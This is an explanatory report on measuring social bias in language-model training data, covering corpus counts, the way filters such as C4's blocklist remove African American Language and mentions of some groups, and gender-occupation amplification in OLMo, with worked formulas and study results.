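|---|---|---|
| Arab | generosity, hospitality, astronaut | terrorist, bomb, civilians |
| Black | Oprah, Pulitzer, congresswoman | cops, breathe, shot, misconduct |
| White | loving, refusal, parks | supremacist, racists, breathe, roof |
| Chinese | scientists, innovation, wise | theft, debt, racist |
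| Mexican | guitar, painter, proudly | drug, illegal, deportation |

Some of these are familiar stereotypes, but others seem to come from news stories that the classifier mislabeled. "Breathe" probably comes from reports of Black men who said "I can't breathe" while police restrained them. The word appears as negative for both Black and white people, although in these stories the Black person is usually the victim and the white person the officer. "Roof" is probably Dylann Roof, the white gunman who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. "Refusal" and "parks" suggest Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In that case, the classifier counted the writer's admiration for Parks as positive sentiment toward the white passenger.

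News in the corpus also makes the results specific to a period. The words most typical of "Ukrainian" include "inquiry", "Trump", "phone" and "call", which fit the impeachment inquiry of 2019 much better than the war that began in 2022. An auditor can check for this by comparing years. Infini-News' *API v2* documents a news corpus search service that can restrict searches to chosen crawl years.

Within the race class, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at just over 20%. This share covers only sentences that use the word "white" about people, which are a small and unusual part of everything written about white people. Writers often leave a white person's race unstated and mention it when race matters to the story, as in a report of a racist attack. The figure therefore doesn't show that the web is hostile to white people in general.

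### Removing negative sentences

Udagawa and colleagues then tried to correct the imbalance by randomly discarding negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. For example, if 20,000 of 100,000 sentences about white people were negative, they would keep only 808 of those, or 1% of the 80,808 sentences remaining.

In sentences about white people, the rate of "supremacist" fell to 19% of its former level and the rate of "racists" to 18%. In sentences about Arabs, "terrorist" fell to 46% and "assaults" to 26%. "Generosity" and "hospitality" rose to as much as 112%, because the same favourable sentences were now part of a smaller total.

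These results show only that the procedure changes the text. The team did not train a language model on the rebalanced sentences, because of the cost, so the study provides no evidence that any model would write more fairly. (Research on open models has tested whether counts predict behaviour.) The method also removes information. For example, it would probably discard a sentence reporting that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. Discarding 96% of such reports would weaken the link between "white" and "racist", but it would also leave a model with far fewer accounts of racist violence. A more cautious developer could limit the removals to sentences that express the writer's own hostility, if a classifier could identify them reliably.

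### Correcting a count by hand

Auditors do not need a perfect classifier to get a usable count, because they can measure how often it is wrong. Suppose a keyword search for "blind" returns 10,000 matches. The auditor draws 400 at random, reads them, and finds that 300 really refer to blind people. The estimated precision is 75%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.042$$

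or about 4 points. The search therefore found between roughly 7,100 and 7,900 true mentions, with 7,500 as the best estimate. The auditor should repeat the check for each group. If another keyword also returns 10,000 matches but has a precision of 95%, it has about 9,500 true mentions, and the equal raw counts hide a real difference.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used this method in *What's In My Big Data?* to estimate how much personal information ten large corpora contain. They checked 100 random matches for each kind of information in each corpus and scaled the counts by the share that were real. In mC4-en, 66% of the sampled matches for phone numbers were real, which gave an estimate of 4 billion phone numbers. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on that 66% is about 9 percentage points, or more than half a billion phone numbers either way.

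None of this accounts for mentions the keywords missed. All 400 sentences in the example came from the matches, so a sentence about "a man who lost his sight" could not be among them. The sample would look the same whether the true total was 8,000 or 30,000.

To estimate the missing mentions, the auditor has to read text that did not match. Suppose there are 990,000 such sentences, and 2 out of a random 400 mention blind people. That suggests about 5,000 missed mentions, but the 95% range runs from about 600 to almost 18,000. Because random reading turns up so few rare mentions, it usually works better to search for likely alternatives, such as "lost his sight", "guide dog" or "visually impaired", and check a sample of the matches for each. This still leaves out mentions that use phrases nobody thought to search for.

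### Searching trillions of words

A sample of 3 million documents is large enough to study common groups, but auditors need to search the whole corpus for rare ones. Reading trillions of words for every query would be far too slow.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a suffix array, which works rather like the index of a book. The software treats the text from each position in the corpus onwards as an entry and sorts the entries alphabetically, so all the entries that begin with "blind applicants" are next to each other. To count the phrase, the software finds the first and last of these entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. Finding each one takes about 40 steps in a list of a trillion entries. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is.

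The largest corpus that infini-gram's *API Endpoint* now lists has 4.6 trillion tokens and is the training data of OLMo 2, an open-data model. The service can also count co-occurrences, where two terms appear within a set distance of each other (100 tokens by default). But if either term has more than 50,000 matches, the software estimates the count from a random subset of documents, and according to the documentation, even a simple pair like "birds" and "oil" can return a count of zero. An auditor who pairs "she" with a job title could easily run into this problem. The licence for the downloadable infini-gram package prohibits commercial use, so a bank might have to build its own index or hire a university group.

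Suffix arrays take up so much space that storing one for all of Common Crawl would cost about $560,000 a month, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by infini-gram's developer. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues used a compressed index that needs only 44% as much space as the text. They estimated that indexing the full archive would take 1,200 days on one large machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

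Nobody has yet counted social groups in Common Crawl. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers the seven crawls from January to July 2025 and two older corpora. It searches for one string at a time, is case-sensitive, and ignores word boundaries. A search for "male" therefore also counts "female", and a search for "asian" counts "Caucasian" but misses "Asian".

*What's In My Big Data* (WIMBD) takes a broader approach, offering phrase search and sixteen ready-made analyses, including ones of duplicates, toxic language and the sentiment of text near demographic terms. One of its findings is that about half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, are duplicates. This affects any count of groups, because an insulting article that a thousand sites have copied adds a thousand to the total. The code is open, but WIMBD has search indexes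 for only five of its ten corpora, and users must apply for access.

These tools all match strings of characters, not meanings. They can replace the keyword step in Udagawa and colleagues' work, but somebody still has to decide which matches refer to people and what the text implies about them.

### Mention, regard and authorship

A claim that a corpus "represents" deaf people well could mean that the corpus mentions them often, describes them favourably, or contains much of their writing. A corpus can score high on one of these measures and low on another, as the invented example below shows.

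| Source | Sentences that mention deaf people | Negative among these | Pages by deaf authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital websites | 5,000 | 2% | 10 |
| Crime reports | 1,000 | 40% | 0 |
| Gardening forum run by deaf people | 50 | 0% | 2,000 |

Most of the mentions come from hospital sites, where the wording is polite. Nearly all the writing by deaf people is on the forum, where members discuss tomatoes and seldom have reason to mention deafness. Removing the forum would cut the number of mentions by less than 1% and barely change the share of negative sentences, but it would remove almost everything in the corpus that deaf people wrote.

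Improving each quantity also requires a different change to the data. Adding hospital pages would raise the number of mentions, and removing crime reports would improve regard, but neither would add pages by deaf authors. The 97 keywords and the regard classifier measure mentions and regard, and were never meant to measure authorship.

Authorship is the hardest of the three to count, because most web pages don't describe their authors. An auditor can look for people who identify themselves, sites that serve a particular community, or features of a dialect. Each method misses many writers and misclassifies others. Authorship matters most when a developer filters text by style, because such a filter can remove much of what a group has written while keeping nearly everything others have written about it.

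## African American Language and the filters that select training text

Developers discard most web text before training on it. GPT-3's developers started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Choosing the filters is the closest equivalent in language modelling to a bank choosing the features for its model. Developers decide which documents a language model learns from, although nobody picks the variables it extracts from the billions of sentences in them. They write that decision as a rule, which they can rerun with a different setting to see what changes.

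### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a blocklist. C4, a corpus of 365 million English pages from April 2019, excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", so it can remove medical advice as well as pornography.

A quality classifier compares each page with text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia, books, or pages that Reddit users recommended. Training teaches the classifier to tell this reference text from random web pages. In one common design, a document's score is

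$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots)}}$$

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the frequencies of particular words, the w's are learned weights, and b is a constant. The developer keeps documents that score above a threshold. "Finna", which means "about to" in African American Language, hardly ever appears in an encyclopedia and would probably get a negative weight, although nobody set out to penalise the dialect. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

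A toxicity classifier works similarly, but it learns from examples that people have labelled as insults, threats or obscenity. Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments, gives each text a score from 0 to 1. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), Perspective API's documentation recommends a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Two developers using the same classifier can therefore discard very different amounts of text.

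Each of these filters is itself a small feature-based model. It accepts or rejects documents on the basis of their words, much as the invented bank's loan model accepts or rejects applicants. An auditor can therefore compare groups by their retention rates, just as a reviewer compares approval rates:

$$R_g = \frac{\text{documents from group } g \text{ that the filter keeps}}{\text{documents from group } g \text{ before filtering}}$$

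Dividing one group's rate by another's gives a counterpart to the four-fifths ratio. A group can be the people who wrote the documents or the people mentioned in them.

### The 2021 audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

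They then used an existing model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The model was trained on 60 million tweets and on census data about race and ethnicity in the places the tweets came from. The last column of the table divides each variety's retention rate by the rate for White-aligned English.

| Most likely variety | Removed | Kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1.00 |
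| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |

If these pages were job applicants, the last two groups would fail the four-fifths rule. But as in the loan example, the gap could have two causes. Pages in African American English may contain more of what the list was meant to catch, or the list may reject harmless pages in African American English more often than other harmless pages. Song lyrics, for instance, often contain listed words.

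Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for races and ethnicities. Among 50 removed pages that mentioned lesbians or gay people, the team judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and some of these discussed same-sex marriage. The team didn't do the same reading for dialects, so the cause of the 42% figure is unclear. They advised corpus builders to stop using blocklists and to document what they exclude.

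Developers have only partly followed this advice. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports and finds that several newer corpora use toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites or human reviewers. The makers of Dolma, an open corpus, tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects. RedPajama-v2 is a large pool of web text published with filter scores, so users can set their own thresholds. But word lists are still in use, and developers now disclose less about their filtering. The report on Google's Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and the reviewed reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe any filtering for harm.

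### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammar. In "he be driving", "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAL in twelve open corpora, with FineWeb-Edu, a strictly educational selection, as a baseline. They used the same tweet-trained model as the C4 audit and counted a document if AAL was its most likely variety.

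| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The sampled figures are rough. For RedPajama-v2, the published counts work out at 0.39%, about twice the percentage reported.

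Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the make-up of the US population and conclude that every corpus under-represents AAL. That comparison is imprecise, because the English-language web is international and many AAL speakers use mainstream English when writing for strangers. Comparing a corpus before and after filtering gives better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the right share would be. C4's blocklist reduced the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but removed only 8% of all pages. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, and its share of AAL is about one thirty-third as large, so a page labelled AAL was about 3% as likely as the average page to be kept.

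But many of the labels are wrong. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 and its unfiltered version. They found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts that the model had given a 50–60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23.0% of those it had given a probability above 90%. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. When the results are weighted by the number of C4 documents at each probability level from 50% upwards, about 42% of the labels are right. If that held for all of C4's labelled documents, the true share of AAL would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%, not counting any AAL that the model missed.

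### Authentic writing and caricature

Of the C4 texts in which the three readers did find AAL, they thought 51% were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. About 70% of those didn't seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts and posts from companies' social media accounts, including one in which a company told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. Song lyrics were another large source. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are authentic, but they don't show how people talk to a bank or a chatbot.

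The readers considered 28.9% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures deserve much less weight than the 51%, because the readers agreed less about them. Cohen's kappa was 0.62 for whether the writer was a native speaker, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping, which is no better than chance. Each pair of readers also had only about 14 such texts in common.

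A text can also be useful for training a model even if it is unsuitable as output. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users would presumably still want the chatbot to understand them when they write in AAL, and a model whose AAL training text is mostly lyrics and advertising may not. Adding more lyrics and advertising would raise the AAL share of a corpus but add little everyday speech.

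### Which filters keep mainstream English

Deas and colleagues ran sixteen filters on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents that the dialect model confidently labelled AAL and the same number that it confidently labelled mainstream English. They standardised each filter's scores and compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen of the sixteen filters scored mainstream English higher, including the language-identification and toxicity filters. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference text, which is surprising given how little AAL an encyclopedia contains.

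The researchers did not choose thresholds, so the experiment shows which kind of text each filter scores higher but not how many documents it would remove. The sample is also weak, because it consists of documents with an AAL probability of at least 80%, and the readers had found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts at that level. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have been marking down lists of artists' names as much as a dialect.

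A second experiment avoids this problem by using text of known origin: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest, and twelve scored tweets above lyrics. Most filters therefore score ordinary speech fairly well, but transcripts of it are rare online. The team concludes that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. A developer who wants a model to understand AAL would probably gain more by obtaining recorded conversations, with the speakers' consent, than by adjusting a filter's threshold.

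### Whose names the harm filters remove

To study people mentioned in text, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 documents from a 2024 crawl and used software to find personal names. They linked the names to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, including African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

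| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
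| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Each of the five harm filters removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate, while the two quality filters removed more mentions of men. C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men. It kept 95.8% of the mentions of Western women and 97.7% of those of Western men, a retention ratio of 0.98, which would easily pass a four-fifths test. Women were already underrepresented in the crawl, at 21.5% of all mentions, and the blocklist reduced their share only to 21.2%.

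"Pornographic actor" was the most frequent occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, although it was not among the five most frequent before filtering. Part of the gap therefore comes from removing pornography, as the filters were intended to do. The method finds only people famous enough to be in the database, so it would miss a sentence about "a Nigerian nurse".

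The three toxicity classifiers differed widely in what they flagged as harmful. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text, and kept a larger share of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged than of all sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept more than 90% of flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences, and the OpenWebText filter kept 69% of flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences. No human labelled this text, so "harmful" here means only that another filter had flagged it.

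A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, added human readers. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that at least one filter had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how to scrape a wart for examination. The 88.5% is probably too high an estimate for flagged text in general, because the team chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them.

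The follow-up also reports that C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The team calculated both rates only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The blocklist therefore accounts for more of the flags on sentences about transgender people, but these rates don't measure what share of all such sentences a developer would lose.

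### The case for filtering

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) argue for better filters. They used a long prompt to GPT-4 Omni to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They labeled pages "toxic" if they promote harm and "topical" if they discuss it, such as a news report on a riot or a guide to suicide prevention. They found that 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb was toxic. C4's blocklist had therefore let through a good deal of harmful text, even though it also removed medical and legal pages.

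They also took 10,376 passages from these pages, cut each one off partway, and had six open-weight models continue it. The continuations were toxic 26.7% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the opening was toxic. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so the figures overstate how much toxicity users of a finished assistant would see.

Mendu and colleagues propose HarmFormer, a classifier that separates toxic pages from topical ones. In principle, this answers much of the criticism of blocklists, because a page about same-sex marriage would count as safe or topical and stay in. The classifier works well for sexual content, with an F1 score of 0.91, but badly for hate and violence, with a score of 0.51. For hate and violence, 41% of its positive labels were wrong and it missed 56% of the true cases. Most of the false positives were pages that reported hateful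 acts or statements without endorsing them, and such reports are often about the victims. A developer who used HarmFormer to remove racist abuse could therefore also remove accounts of that abuse. Mendu and colleagues do not give error rates by group, and they left training a model on the filtered text to future work.

### What unfiltered text does to a model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of C4 and another corpus. Removing toxic pages reduced the models' toxic output, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in general. Removing low-quality pages improved their answers but increased their toxic output. That increase fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that abuse tends to pass quality filters.

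In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately added abusive text to the training data, mixing C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for hostility to minorities. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the mixture, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about thirteen demographic groups.

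| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. After each treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. A proposed explanation is that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The benefit under steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. These models are very small by current standards, and a bank that downloads a base model and skips the later treatment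 would get the more toxic version.

Developers also filter to save computing power, since training on spam uses computation that could go to better pages. Recent evidence on this point is divided. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models did better after several passes over a small, high-quality selection than after one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares standard filters with unfiltered Common Crawl and describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to poor text. If so, developers would lose less by loosening their quality filters than they have assumed.

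These experiments support keeping some abusive text, or at least not removing it blindly. They provide little evidence about dialect, because 4chan posts are mostly hostile writing about minorities, not writing by them. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) summarises two 2021 studies that provide more direct evidence, one by Xu and others and one by Welbl and others. Both found that removing toxic text from training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A toxicity filter can therefore protect people from abuse but leave them with a model that handles their language less well. Later training stages can add to the problem, because reward models may also have a dialect bias.

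### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor first needs the text from before and after filtering, or matching random samples of both. With only the final corpus, the auditor can't tell whether AAL is scarce because the crawler didn't collect it or because a filter removed it. Fixing the first problem requires new sources, while fixing the second requires a different filter.

The auditor also needs every filter's settings: the word list or classifier, its reference texts, its threshold, and its place in the sequence. Small gaps multiply when filters run in sequence. If three filters each keep AAL at 90% of the rate for mainstream English, and they act independently, together they keep it at about 73% of that rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

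Finally, the developer should report retention rates by group, as Stranisci and colleagues recommend for flag rates. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this for authors in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' stated occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. One set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. It also removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors', perhaps because designers' sites are mostly pictures and product lists. The team left out race and gender, which few owners state.

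Overall rates still count harmful and harmless pages together, so the auditor should have people read a sample of both the kept and the rejected pages. In this invented example, a filter has processed 10,000 pages in each variety.

| | AAL | Mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages removed | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Harmless pages removed | 1,800 of 8,000 (22.5%) | 400 of 9,000 (4.4%) |
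| All pages kept | 70% | 90% |

The filter catches harmful pages equally well in both varieties, and more of the AAL pages are harmful. But it also discards harmless AAL pages at five times the rate for harmless mainstream pages, and the larger number of harmful AAL pages doesn't justify that difference. The people who judge the pages should include AAL speakers, since others may mistake ordinary usage for abuse.

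A developer who has deleted the text that the filters rejected can usually recreate it, because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls online. Dodge and colleagues say that rebuilding C4 from its published scripts costs thousands of dollars.

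## Gender and occupation in the training text of open models

Counting words in a corpus helps a bank only if the counts help predict what the model will write. Researchers can test this only with a model whose training text they can search, such as OLMo, whose developers publish both the model and its training corpus, Dolma. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared OLMo with Dolma on gender and occupation. Pronouns and job titles are easy to count, and official US statistics give the real share of women in each job.

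### Pronouns near job titles

The team listed 220 occupations, from accountant to zoologist, and replaced titles such as "chairman" with neutral ones. For each occupation they drew 100,000 Dolma documents that contained the word and split them into sentences. They then counted gendered words, such as "she", "husband" or "uncle", in the sentences that also named the occupation. This gives each occupation o a women's share:

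$$TS_o = \frac{\text{female words near } o}{\text{female words near } o + \text{male words near } o}$$

The count is crude. For example, the sentence "The nurse told him to sit down" adds a male mention to "nurse", although "him" refers to the patient. The words "model" and "driver" also produce false matches.

In Dolma, female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of the 220 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. Women were also scarcer in Dolma than in the American workforce, which is itself segregated by gender.

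Thaler and colleagues then had the models continue 23 prompts, of which 13 were neutral ("On a typical day, the [occupation]"), five flattering and five unflattering. Each model wrote 50 texts for every combination of occupation, prompt and one of four sampling methods, about a million texts in total. The team counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and discarded the rest.

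The study tested three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers (SFT), and a version trained on preference data as well (Instruct). The women's shares in the base model's texts correlated strongly with those in Dolma for every prompt and sampling method. For the two fine-tuned versions, the correlation was moderate to low. The table shows, for some groups of occupations, by how many percentage points the women's share in the models' texts differed from the share in Dolma.

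| Occupations | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

On average, the women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's texts than in Dolma, its training text, but 10.5 points higher in SFT's and 27.1 points higher in Instruct's. In computing and mathematics, it rose from about 18% in Dolma to about 65% in Instruct's texts. It changed much less in repair and construction, so the original ranking of male-dominated occupations partly remained.

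Whether Instruct is fairer depends on the standard. The average occupation is 25 points away from an even split between men and women in Dolma, 35 in the base model, 21 in SFT and 25 in Instruct. On average, Instruct is as far from an even split as the corpus, but it often skews toward the opposite gender.

Simple imitation of the fine-tuning data doesn't explain this change. In SFT's example answers, 61% of the gendered mentions were male. In the preference data, the answers that raters preferred also leaned male, though less than the ones they rejected (an average imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%). A model that copied either dataset would still write mostly about men. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training pushed Instruct away from the more stereotyped rejected answers, and it may have overshot. Part of the change may also come from the wording of the prompts, because the base model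 had to finish a sentence, while the fine-tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]".

### Computing amplification

A model amplifies a bias if its output is more lopsided than its training data. Suppose that 90% of the gendered mentions near "receptionist" in a corpus are "she", and that the model writes "she" in 97% of its completions about receptionists. Thaler and colleagues subtract one share from the other:

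$$\text{change} = GP_o - TS_o = 97\% - 90\% = +7 \text{ points}$$

Here GP is the share in the generated text. The seven-point difference is large in relative terms. "He" falls from 10% in the corpus to 3% in the model's writing, so male receptionists are less than a third as common there, and the odds of "she" rise from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

If the example also includes roofers, with "she" in 10% of mentions in the corpus and 3% of completions, their change is −7 points. The average over the two occupations is then zero, although the model has exaggerated both stereotypes. An auditor can avoid this cancelling by reversing the sign for occupations that lean male in the corpus, which gives +7 for each. The cancelling matters less for OLMo because so few occupations in Dolma lean female. A negative average for OLMo mostly means a stronger stereotype.

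A model can also learn the corpus share correctly and still amplify it when it writes. Most systems let the user set a temperature T, which makes likely words more likely when it is below 1. If the model gives "she" a probability p and "he" the remainder, it writes "she" with probability

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

With p = 0.9, the result is 90% at T = 1, 96% at T = 0.7 and close to 100% as T approaches zero. One of the four sampling methods in the OLMo study used a temperature of 0.7. Sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in the women's share, which the team takes as evidence that their results are robust. But a shift of a few percentage points would still be consistent with that figure, because the share varies so much between occupations.

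Discarding texts that contain both male and female words could also produce amplification by itself. Suppose a model writes two gendered words in each text about roofers, and each word has an independent 10% chance of being female. Then 1% of texts have two female words, 81% have two male words, and 18% are mixed. Discarding the mixed texts leaves women with a share of 1 in 82, or 1.2%, although 10% of the model's gendered words were female. The effect would be much smaller in real texts, where the pronouns usually refer to one person. But it works in the same direction as the base model's −8.5 points, and the Dolma count didn't discard mixed passages. An auditor should use the same counting rule for the corpus and the output.

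### When the bias appears

OLMo's finished versions show the result of training but not how the model changed along the way. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The checkpoints came from OLMo 2, in sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from two other families of open models, Pythia and DataDecide.

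The study mainly used two benchmarks made of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 examples from StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering race, gender, religion and other characteristics. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, such as a sentence that calls Italians lazy and a copy that calls them diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The study also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, but its scores were unreliable early in training because the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question.

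The table follows the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on CrowS-Pairs.

| Stage | Gender | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 59.8% |
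| After post-training | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 59.7% |

Mid-training is a shorter stage after the main pretraining, and post-training covers the fine-tuning and preference stages. Yahia and colleagues report that bias is acquired within the first 6.82% of pretraining. The overall score gained almost nine of its eventual 14 points in the first 0.5%.

The first row shows why a score of 50% can't be assumed to be neutral. Before training, the model's parameters are random and it has learned nothing about women or Muslims, yet it selected the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and only 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because the sentences differ in length and wording. The final religion score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that the model is biased against religious stereotypes. The religion score rose by about 23 points during training, while the gender score rose by only about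 nine.

### Co-occurrence and the model's preferences

Yahia and colleagues suspected that the model picks up stereotypes because they are frequent word patterns, which it has to learn in order to predict text. They tested this on a random sample of 280 shards (files) from the largest part of OLMo 2's corpus, and on about 21 billion tokens of the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia. For each pair of words u and v, they computed the pointwise mutual information:

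$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{M \times n_{uv}}{n_u \times n_v}$$

n_u and n_v are the number of times words u and v appear, n_uv is the number of times they appear within 40 words of each other, and M is the number of words in the sample. The team added 1 to each of the three counts to avoid zeros. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the anti-stereotyped word's value from the stereotyped word's. Suppose "Italy" appears near "lazy" 600 times and near "diligent" 100 times, and "lazy" is three times as common as "diligent" overall. The difference is log₂(6/3) = 1, which means that "lazy" is twice as strongly associated with "Italy" as "diligent" is, after adjusting for how common each word is. Like the pronoun count, this measure ignores meaning, so an article denying that Italians are lazy strengthens the association.

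They then ranked the sentence pairs by this difference and by the model's preference, and correlated the two rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 on, it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, for both OLMo 2 and Pythia. It rose sharply at first and then stayed fairly level, even through post-training. It also held for most kinds of bias when each was considered separately.

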